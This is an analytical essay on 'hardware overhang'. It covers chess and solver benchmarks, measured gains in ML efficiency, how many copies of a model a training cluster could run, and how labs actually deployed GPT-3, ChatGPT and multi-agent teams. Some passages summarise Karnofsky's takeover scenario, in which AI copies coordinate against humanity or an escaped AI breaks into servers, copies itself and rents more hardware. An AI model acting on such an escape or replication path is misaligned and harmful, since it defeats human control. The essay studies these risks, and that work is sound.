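The post contains a mistake about how strength depends on compute. According to the text, rating rises "approximately with the square of compute", but the graph has a logarithmic axis for compute, so a straight line on it means that rating rises with the logarithm of compute. Cutting compute from 100,000 MIPS to 68, a factor of about 1,470 or ten and a half halvings, lowers the rating by 550 points, about 50 per halving. If rating followed the square of compute, the same cut would divide it by more than two million.

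The logarithm helps explain why the overhang looks so large. Each extra 50 points requires another doubling of compute, so matching a moderate improvement in play takes an enormous amount of hardware. The logarithm is only an approximation, since hippke later said that a doubling adds about 300 points on very slow machines and only about 30 after ten further doublings.

From the chess result, hippke concluded that future algorithms would probably get two to three orders of magnitude more out of 2020 hardware. This is an argument by analogy, because the experiment compared chess programs of the 1990s with later ones and gives no direct evidence of how much the programs of 2020 could still improve. He also suspected that improvements on a 486 were already hitting diminishing returns, because a very slow machine can do only so much with any algorithm.

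Neural networks did less well on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a trained network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a Pentium 200, but Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to play equally well. Larger networks may not fit into an old computer's memory. A rating of 3000 is still remarkable for a computer from the 1990s, so there was headroom for neural networks too. But they depend more on large, modern machines, and almost all of today's leading AI uses neural networks.

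### Better everywhere, or only on bigger machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, written in 2021 after a discussion with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano pointed out that a comparison like this mixes software that is better on any machine with software that is better mainly because it was designed for bigger machines. Only the first kind shows that old chips had unused potential.

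Christiano proposed measuring both how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware, and how much compute the old program needs to keep up with the new one running on modern hardware. If the new program wins with 1 percent of the old hardware, for example, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware, then software improved a hundredfold on the old task, and much of the remaining gain came from adaptation to modern hardware. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment.

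*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) gave the first results, comparing two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. When hippke instead slowed Stockfish 13 until it matched Stockfish 3, the slowdown was a factor of about 27, though he played only ten games. The two factors are close, so most of the improvement seems to be general rather than adaptation to faster processors. But good desktop processors became only about eight times faster over those years, so any effect of adaptation would be hard to see.

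In a comparison over 25 years, hippke attributed 77 percent of the gain in chess ratings to software and 23 percent to hardware, whereas the split over eight years had been about half and half. Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, had a rating of 2415 on a Pentium 90. Stockfish 13 matched it while searching 20,000 positions per move, one 800th of Rebel's 16 million. When both programs had equal time on a modern processor, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18. From this, hippke estimated that modern hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, out of a total gap of 1,215 between the old program on its old computer and the new program on a new one.

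The difference arises because the old program can hardly use the extra compute. Its gains shrink with each doubling, so the longer the period, the more of the improvement counts as software. Part of that software improvement exists only because the newer programs were written for faster machines. The 2020 test supports this, since Stockfish's advantage over contemporary programs narrowed on hardware as slow as a 386. New chess programs are better than old ones even on old machines, but their advantage is larger on new machines. The second half of Christiano's test remains unfinished, because Rebel lost too heavily for anyone to tell how much extra compute would have made the match even.

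One reader objected that chess was a poor choice because its long, steady record was what made it easy to measure. The reader argued that in other fields a single paper can cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases on problems people cared about, and that researchers had found those breakthroughs before the problems mattered. If he is right, room for enormous improvement exists mainly in neglected fields and disappears once many people work on them.

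The same discussion includes an example from the board game Go. KataGo, a program with a trained neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even when it looks at only one continuation per move. Older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters. Old computers could have run such a network, but training one on them would have been impractical. Christiano wanted to exclude this kind of knowledge from the chess test if producing it took more compute than the old programmers could have obtained. The distinction is essential to an overhang claim, because a new idea alone could not have given earlier programmers a program that only later computers can produce.

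Chess software has kept improving. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks compares the winner of a 2006 amateur championship with the latest single-processor version of Stockfish and finds a gain of 950 points, or about 53 a year. This rate is an average over many versions and applies to play at modern speeds, so it doesn't show how much further software could improve play on a 486.

### What happened in the production-planning benchmark

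The benchmark behind the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms in the 2010 report to the US president shows what happens when such headroom runs out. It uses linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets every order. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes how the figure was produced. Robert Bixby, who headed the software company Gurobi, ran versions of the solver CPLEX from different years on the same computer, using a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

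| Version of CPLEX | Time on the same computer | Speed relative to 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

According to the report passage that brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, solving the problem in 1988 would have taken 82 years. That figure can be calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by a thousandfold difference in processor speed.

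The gain appears to have been steady. Software became about 2.0 times faster per year up to the 1997 version and 2.1 times faster per year from then until 2003. Three measurements cannot rule out jumps in between, but they show no sign of one great leap. Progress then nearly stopped, and by 2017 Bixby saw "little progress since 2004" in linear programming. A separate comparison of solvers from around 2001 and 2020 found only a ninefold gain, whereas the earlier trend would have implied a gain of several hundred thousand times.

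Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, comes closer to a real overhang. Researchers had published useful techniques from the 1950s to the 1980s, but commercial solvers made little use of them until 1998, the year Bixby says developers "mined" the backlog of theory. Even so, no version on his chart was more than about ten times faster than the one before. At the long-run rate of 1.8 times a year, a tenfold speedup is about four years of progress.

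By 2017 the total gain since 1991 was more than 1.3 million-fold. Today's software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on today's machine. Bixby sold such software, so he had an interest in showing large gains, but the pattern of a long backlog and a limited jump does not depend on the exact total.

### Measuring efficiency in machine learning

OpenAI made the first prominent measurement for neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019 the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved elevenfold in the same time.

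With EfficientNet, the best design of 2019, AlexNet's developers could have finished training in about three hours instead of five or six days, assuming it used their two gaming cards as efficiently as AlexNet did. GoogLeNet (2014) needed about a quarter of AlexNet's compute, ShuffleNet (2017) needed 1/21, and EfficientNet needed 1/44.

The factor depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting from that point gives a factor of 30. But the comparison starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved over scaling up older systems. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission mattered more. They also found faster progress elsewhere, including a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years.

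A study of language models followed four years later. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They started from the formula that DeepMind had fitted in its Chinchilla work:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more every year, so a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. For example, if the parameters and tokens needed to reach a given loss each halve every 16 months, the compute needed halves every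 eight months.

They tested about 90 versions of the formula on models they had held back from the fit. Their preferred version drops E, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. In that version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 190, and halving every 4.5 months would reduce it by a factor of about 17 million.

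Ho and colleagues' own extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 is 22,000-fold, but they warned against taking it literally. Nothing in their data improved by even 10,000-fold, because nobody had trained early designs with close to modern amounts of compute. Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. One later analysis suggested that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. Ho and colleagues added that some innovations might give little or no benefit in much smaller models.

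### Gains that need large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that warning on small transformers by removing one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a better way to encode word order. Most of these improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but a transformer with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older kind of network that dominated language work before transformers. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, added less than another factor of ten. For small models, the decade's progress therefore came to less than a hundredfold.

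They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extended to the typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend gives the following breakdown:

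| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance of parameters and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any size | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20.

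The large figures are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the usual rules of thumb, would take about 10^17 FLOP to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in a 2023 run. Nobody has trained a very large LSTM with the care that developers now give to transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25 percent, the two large changes still supplied most of the gain. Their estimate leaves out reasoning models. The 2024 figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as theirs, and better data may be one reason for the difference.

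Whether software gains come from better ideas or better data matters to the overhang claim. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses an argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering web text seems to give a one-time gain, but companies can keep paying for new practice problems. If data explains much of the gain, a company with idle chips needs money and time to collect data, as well as good ideas.

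*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is more optimistic about small budgets. It too counts the transformer among the advances that depend on compute, but it attributes much of the progress to advances that also help when compute is scarce, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's main calculations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. FlashAttention gets more from existing chips by saving time and energy, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, which is what Gundlach and colleagues count. Their measure therefore understates what software can do for someone who already owns the hardware.

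Gains that depend on scale weaken the overhang argument. One reason is that old and small computers could not have achieved most of the measured gain. If a researcher had taken the transformer back to 2012, it would have been a useful improvement for owners of that year's graphics cards, but the factor of 352 would have required much larger training runs.

The second concerns the rate of progress after compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates it with two formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

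C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Under the first model, which many forecasts assume, doubling algorithm quality (A) always doubles capability (C). Under the second, an extreme case, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, the hardware term. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then also rises to 1,000, C reaches a million. Under this second model, a forecaster who had watched A and T grow together would greatly overestimate how much better software could do on a fixed set of chips.

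The past trend may also understate how much researchers could improve software if compute stopped growing. They had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs while their budgets grew every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they would look harder if compute were fixed, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. DeepSeek's efficient models, built with limited access to advanced chips, are consistent with this. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about research that has mostly not happened rather than on a measured trend.

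A method that works only at large scale could still produce a jump on existing chips, but only for the few companies that own the largest clusters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats such progress as a multiplier that rises with total compute. On this view, a discovery widens the gap between large and small developers, whereas the old worry was that cheap hardware would let a low-budget team build the first superintelligence. Large-scale methods are also harder to find, because they may look unimpressive or even harmful in the small experiments that researchers try first.

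Estimates of training efficiency also leave out the room for improvement in running finished models, which let a graphics card from 2020 run Qwen's 2026 model. A company can train a small model on a large cluster for much longer than usual, then release it to people who have a single graphics card.

### The size of the headroom and the pace of its use

In every field these studies covered, better software could get much more from the same chips. The last column of the table gives each total as a yearly factor, so that periods of different lengths can be compared.

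| Task | Period | Total saving in compute or time | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, one large problem (Bixby) | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.0 |
| Chess, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 (hippke) | about 25 years | 800 | 1.3 |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 (hippke) | 8 years | 32 | 1.5 |
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Language models, tiny runs (Gundlach) | 2012–2023 | about 20 | 1.3 |
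| Language models, 2023 scale (Gundlach) | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Language models, extrapolated (Ho) | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |

These rates are fast, and in language models they exceed the improvement in hardware per dollar. But even a threefold yearly gain takes more than four years to reach a hundredfold. The possible gains were large enough to cause the sudden jump that early writers on overhangs feared, but researchers achieved them over years or decades.

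Progress was less even than the totals suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers supplied 72 percent of the gain in language models, measured on a logarithmic scale. This single change could look like steady progress because its advantage kept growing as companies paid for larger training runs. If companies had suddenly multiplied their compute in 2018, much of that gain could have arrived at once. The smooth record therefore depended partly on spending rising gradually, and it does not show that discoveries come smoothly.

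Image-recognition algorithms improved faster than earlier evidence suggested they would. In 2013 Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, reviewed progress in chess, Go and several other fields, and found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, mostly in small steps. Hardware improved elevenfold from 2012 to 2019, so her range, applied on a logarithmic scale, would have suggested a 3- to 11-fold gain from algorithms in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain. Most of the researchers who saw their figure found it surprisingly high, and Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast whether the trend would last.

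Extending the trend of required compute halving every 16 months would have given too low a forecast for large language models. Over the six years from August 2020, that trend gives an efficiency gain of about 23 times, while the threefold yearly rate gives about 730 times and the newer sixfold estimate about 47,000 times.

The overhang side's closest thing to a forecast is hippke's estimate of two to three orders of magnitude. At the threefold rate, language models are within that range after six years, and at the sixfold rate they pass it in less than four. The rate for tiny runs gives a factor of only five. hippke named no date or training run size. He may have been right about how much headroom existed, but he did not predict how fast anyone would use it. His most precise forecast was about chess. Before running the 25-year comparison, he expected algorithms to explain about 70 percent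 of the rating gain, give or take 10 points, and he then measured 77 percent.

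## How many copies a lab could run, and how labs deployed their models

The cluster that trains a large model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends, so in this version of the overhang the lab already has the hardware and lacks only the finished model.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of an AI a company could run. He imagined that around 2036 a company creates an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. The computing power used to create it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware, so their number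 might soon reach billions. Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if they all worked together against it, and his argument depends heavily on their number.

### Three tokens run for every token of training

The size of this reserve follows from the rules of thumb for the opening example. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to produce a token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N per token of text, because it also has to calculate how each parameter should change. With D tokens of text:

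training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

tokens the same compute can produce ≈ (6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D

The compute needed per token grows in proportion to a model's number of parameters, both in training and in use. The amount of text a model could process with its training compute therefore depends only on how much text it was trained on.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the same compute could generate about 900 billion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second, about three times the speed of speech, produces 315 million tokens in a year. The compute used to train GPT-3 could therefore run about 2,900 copies for a year.

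The number of copies depends heavily on the speed assumed for each one. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, expected 0.1 to 10 tokens a second to be enough to match a person. At 0.1 tokens a second, the same budget runs 290,000 copies of GPT-3.

The phrase "for a year" also doesn't show how many copies could run at once. In theory, Microsoft's 10,000-processor machine could have trained GPT-3 in about twelve days. It could then have produced 900 billion tokens every twelve days, enough to run 87,000 copies at once for as long as OpenAI kept the machine.

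In practice chips fall short of these figures, because producing a token also requires reading the model's parameters from memory, which is often slower than the arithmetic. The gaming card from the opening example generates 41 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model. This takes about 2.2 trillion operations a second, or 6 percent of the card's peak. Companies get closer to a chip's peak by serving many conversations together, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each. But each conversation also needs its own memory, and long ones need a lot.

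### From thousands of copies to hundreds of millions

Karnofsky took his method from a long report on how much compute it might take to create transformative AI. In that report, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from estimates of the brain's computing power and worked out how much training a neural network of similar power would need. Her formula for training compute can be written as:

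training compute = compute per second of thought × seconds of experience needed in training

If a second of training experience takes as much compute as a second of running, an AI that needs 300 million years of experience to train can run for 300 million years on the same compute, or as 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP per second for running. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years.

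The table compares his example with real and hypothetical training runs. Two rows use the Chinchilla rule of twenty training tokens per parameter.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Copies for a year at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 trillion | 2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 15 trillion | 140,000 |
| Chinchilla rule, about the scale of GPT-6 Astra | 10^27 | 58 trillion | 550,000 |
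| Chinchilla rule, Karnofsky's budget | 10^30 | 1,800 trillion | 17 million |
| Karnofsky's example | 10^30 | 33,000 trillion | 320 million |

Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute, so a training run a hundred times larger yields only ten times as many copies. Reaching hundreds of millions of copies takes both an enormous training run and a model that is small for the compute used to train it. If Karnofsky's AI worked at 10 tokens a second, it would have about 5 trillion parameters and would train on roughly 2,000 times as many tokens as Llama 3.1. The Chinchilla version also reaches 170 million copies at one token a second, but each copy would write more slowly than people speak.

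Cotra expected so much training because she thought an AI might have to learn from tasks whose results take a long time to appear. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while one that learns to run a research project might get it only after months. She called this delay the effective horizon length, considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and named it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate for training compute runs from about 10^31 FLOP with short horizons to 10^38 with long ones.

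Cotra's central estimate for running the AI was 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, her median estimates of training compute would be enough to run between 32 million and 320 trillion copies for a year, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Karnofsky described his figure of 10^14 as about a tenth of the report's central estimate. It is a tenth of her estimate for the human brain, but a hundredth of her estimate for the AI. With his training compute and her estimate for running the AI, the number of copies would fall to about 3 million. He also wrote that her central assumptions would give a larger number than his, which is true for most of her range but false at the short-horizon end.

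The number of copies a lab could run depends on how inefficiently neural networks learn. If an AI could reach adult human ability from thirty years of experience, as people do, the compute used to train it would be enough to run fewer than a hundred copies for a year. Such an AI might still spread quickly, because the world would have plenty of other chips, but its training compute would no longer indicate how many copies could run.

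Karnofsky's forecast about human-level copies is untested, because nobody has trained a model with 10^30 FLOP and the best models of late 2026 still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test of office tasks. But the ratio behind the forecast applies to any language model, and six years of commercial deployment show how companies use the capacity.

### Who could use GPT-3

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020 to a limited group of customers and researchers. By September it had received tens of thousands of requests for access, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access through its own servers instead of publishing the model: the income would pay for research; the models were "very expensive to run", so few others could have used them; and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service, and widen access as it learned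 more. Staff had to approve every app built on GPT-3 before it went live.

The number of copies therefore depended on a lab's decisions as well as its hardware. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that its customers' applications were generating 4.5 billion words a day. It has published similar figures since, and each can be converted into an equivalent number of copies, each handling 10 tokens a second.

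| Date | Volume reported by OpenAI | Tokens per second | Equivalent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4.5 billion words written a day | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| February 2024 | 100 billion words written a day | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| October 2025 | 6 billion tokens processed a minute for developers | 100 million | up to 10 million |

The 2025 figure includes input text, which is usually much longer than the output, and excludes ChatGPT. All three figures cover several models, including small ones.

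Nine months after launch, OpenAI was running the equivalent of more than twice as many copies as GPT-3's training budget would support for a year, but only about a twelfth of what Microsoft's machine could in theory have run. The volume then grew more than twentyfold in three years. The copies came in large numbers, but over years, as customers, approvals and new servers were added. No lab switched a whole training cluster to running its new model on the day the model was finished.

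Karnofsky had also considered a world where people deliberately run only a few human-level AIs. He thought this might be just as dangerous, borrowing Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Any AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. This danger requires a lot of computing power that an escaped AI could obtain. OpenAI's caution with GPT-3 did not by itself create a large stock of spare computing power, since the company and its partner Microsoft had other uses for their processors. The danger would be a more serious concern if governments restricted a powerful model while chip production continued.

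### ChatGPT and the caps that followed

ChatGPT is the best-known case of a model that was ready before most people could use it. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, after tuning it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. InstructGPT, an earlier version that followed instructions, had been available to developers since January. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history published by MIT Technology Review in 2023, Liam Fedus of OpenAI says ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, and that the team added conversational data and adjusted the training for ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff did not want to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

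A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release. Visitors often met a notice that it was at capacity, which suggests that OpenAI had no large stock of idle processors. In February 2023 OpenAI began to charge $20 a month for access at busy times. After GPT-4 came out in March, OpenAI soon limited paying users to 25 GPT-4 messages every three hours. In November it stopped accepting new subscribers for a month because it could not keep up with demand. When o1-preview, its first reasoning model, came out in September 2024, subscribers could send it only 30 messages a week.

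A usage cap on a flat-rate subscription also keeps heavy users from costing the seller more than they pay, so it does not prove that every processor was busy. The halt to new subscriptions is stronger evidence that they were, because it meant turning away paying customers.

OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022. In the seven months before releasing it, the company could have run a great many copies in private on the cluster that had trained it. Under the overhang argument, a lab in this position would run copies on a mass scale, but OpenAI spent much of that time testing GPT-4 and training it to refuse harmful requests. A large private workforce of copies would have been of little use, though, because GPT-4 could not do a remote worker's job. A company with a more capable model would have a much stronger reason to run one.

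### Capability overhang

About a week after ChatGPT's release, the technology site The Verge used "capability overhang" to mean abilities that a model already has but nobody has discovered or put to use. As in the "product overhang", the idle resource is the finished model, but here people don't know what it can do or lack a convenient way to use it.

This claim does not imply that labs had spare chips. The GPT-3.5 models could write letters and computer programs for most of 2022, but few people outside the industry tried them until OpenAI released a chat interface. Demand then overwhelmed its servers. Similarly, PaLM solved more math problems when asked to write out its steps, but each answer took more computing to produce. Discovering a capability overhang can therefore use up a hardware overhang. A capability overhang can also exist when every processor is busy, so evidence that people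 underuse a model's abilities doesn't establish that a lab could run millions more copies of it.

### What a lab would have to give up

A lab uses a small part of its chips' computing time for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put the cost of running OpenAI's models for users at $1.8 billion that year.

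On these figures, OpenAI spent more than three and a half times as much on running its models as on the final training runs. The copy formula counts only the compute of one such run, so it underestimates how much a large lab can run. When training ends, most of these processors also go back to experiments that the lab values, rather than becoming available to run copies as the formula implies.

The more of its compute a lab already uses to serve users, the less it can suddenly increase the number of copies it runs. Running models took about 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so the company could have run a little under four times as many copies by stopping all research. Epoch AI estimates that the share was about 40 percent while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model in 2025, which would have left room for two and a half times as many. These figures are rough, since chips that suit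 training may be less good at serving users, but they suggest that even giving up all research would have multiplied OpenAI's copies by only a small number, far short of a thousandfold.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. When owners can rent spare chips to competitors, leaving those chips idle means losing income.

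### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen sharply. In 2021 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for the largest version of GPT-3. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents per million output tokens for GPT-4o mini, a far better model. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

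If people had kept asking for the same work, a hundredfold fall in price would have left a lot of hardware unused. But many customers wanted the newest model, and its price fell much less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for both GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024.

The newest models also generate far more tokens per answer. For example, GPT-4o might solve a problem in 300 tokens, at $10 per million, while o1-preview might use 10,000 tokens, at $60 per million. The GPT-4o answer would then cost 0.3 cents and the o1-preview answer 60 cents, or 200 times as much. At 10 tokens a second, the GPT-4o answer would take half a minute and the o1-preview answer almost 17 minutes.

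Longer reasoning therefore leaves the number of copies in Karnofsky's sense unchanged, since the same chips still produce the same number of tokens, but each copy finishes less work. In this example, a copy that used to answer 120 questions an hour now answers fewer than four. A lab can restore the old speed by running the model about 33 times faster, but one copy then uses the capacity that the formula assigns to 33. This is not necessarily a loss, because reasoning models solve problems that earlier models could not solve at any speed.

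Agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by itself, use even more. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures how much OpenAI's own researchers use them, valued at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long, but it shows how much computing power a few skilled users can put to work.

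### A thousand copies on one proof

Most copies of a model work for separate customers and have no information about one another. The closest thing so far to Karnofsky's coordinated workforce is a team of agents with one goal. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

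Dozens of agents did this work with guidance from one researcher, and wrote about 6 billion tokens. One copy writing 10 tokens a second would take 19 years to write that many. By the copy formula, the compute used for a training run on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1's, could write 7,500 times as much. This comparison leaves out the tokens the agents read, which can take more compute than the tokens they write.

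In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second attempt with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than in the first attempt, with a third as many tokens and no researcher directing them. Besides being more numerous, these agents ran a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier proof, a list of 60 statements to prove and a one-sentence sketch of the route.

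Besides AI chips, running many agents together required a way to coordinate them and enough ordinary computing resources. In the original project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded only after moving to a platform that recorded which parts were still unproved. For the later experiment, Martin and colleagues first put the agents on one shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of ordinary memory, disk space or processing power. The team then gave each agent its own small virtual computer and let the agents share notes and claim tasks through a database.

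The experiment supports Karnofsky's view that many copies of one model can pursue a single goal within hours of starting. But a proof is unusually well suited to this, because it divides into parts that a computer can check. If a thousand agents worked on a company's strategy, there would be no such test, and people might have to read a thousand opinions.

### Whether the chips have enough to do

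By 2026, the numbers in Karnofsky's post no longer looked too high for the world as a whole. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. They estimated the number of processors from expected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production, then multiplied it by the number of agents each processor can run at once. Running day and night, agents based on the best current models would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That is roughly 33 to 167 million agents, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

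These totals come from three years of worldwide production, while Karnofsky described one company on the day it finished training. The capacity also arrives gradually, and companies order it because they expect to run agents on it. Anyone who extrapolated the growth in chip sales could have predicted a large population of agents without assuming that chips lay idle.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has repeated the claim about a single company. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. The copy formula gives roughly the same order of magnitude as the lower end of his estimate. If a training run of 10^27 FLOP lasts three months and follows the Chinchilla rule, its cluster could afterwards run about 700,000 copies at ten times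 the speed of speech. Amodei's agreement with Karnofsky is weak confirmation because Amodei was a technical adviser on Cotra's report.

So far demand has kept up with supply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from getting more tokens out of each unit of computing power. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which suggests that this gain has not left chips unused. Longer reasoning and agents account for at least part of the growth in demand, although published figures don't separate their effect from that of growth in the number of users.

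The industry could still end up with more capacity than customers will pay to use. If only a fifth of the capacity in Li and Bye's main estimate earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices may fall enough to close the gap, or customers may find much more for agents to do. Otherwise the industry will own many idle chips and finished models that could run on them.

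## AI researchers running on existing chips

Idle chips would matter most if the models running on them could do AI research. Copies of a model could improve their own software so that the same chips could run more copies, which would find the next improvement sooner. This is the boldest overhang prediction, because progress could become explosive without any new hardware. Carl Shulman expressed it as an equation in a November 2008 guest post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in the book of their debate.

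### Shulman's equation

Shulman was writing about brain emulations. He considered the moment when a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire another person. From then on, progress depends on the supply of hardware rather than the supply of experts. He called the project's stock of knowledge s and counted it in researcher-years already spent on improving the design. The amount of hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Efficiency depends on knowledge, so:

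growth of s per year = h × e(s)

Shulman did not give a formula for e. A simple choice is a power law:

e = a × s^r

Here a is a constant, and r measures how strongly past research raises efficiency. Each doubling of s multiplies e by 2^r. If s₀ is the knowledge at the start and t is the time in years, the solution is:

s = [s₀^(1−r) + (1−r) × a × h × t]^(1/(1−r)), if r is not 1

s = s₀ × exp(a × h × t), if r = 1

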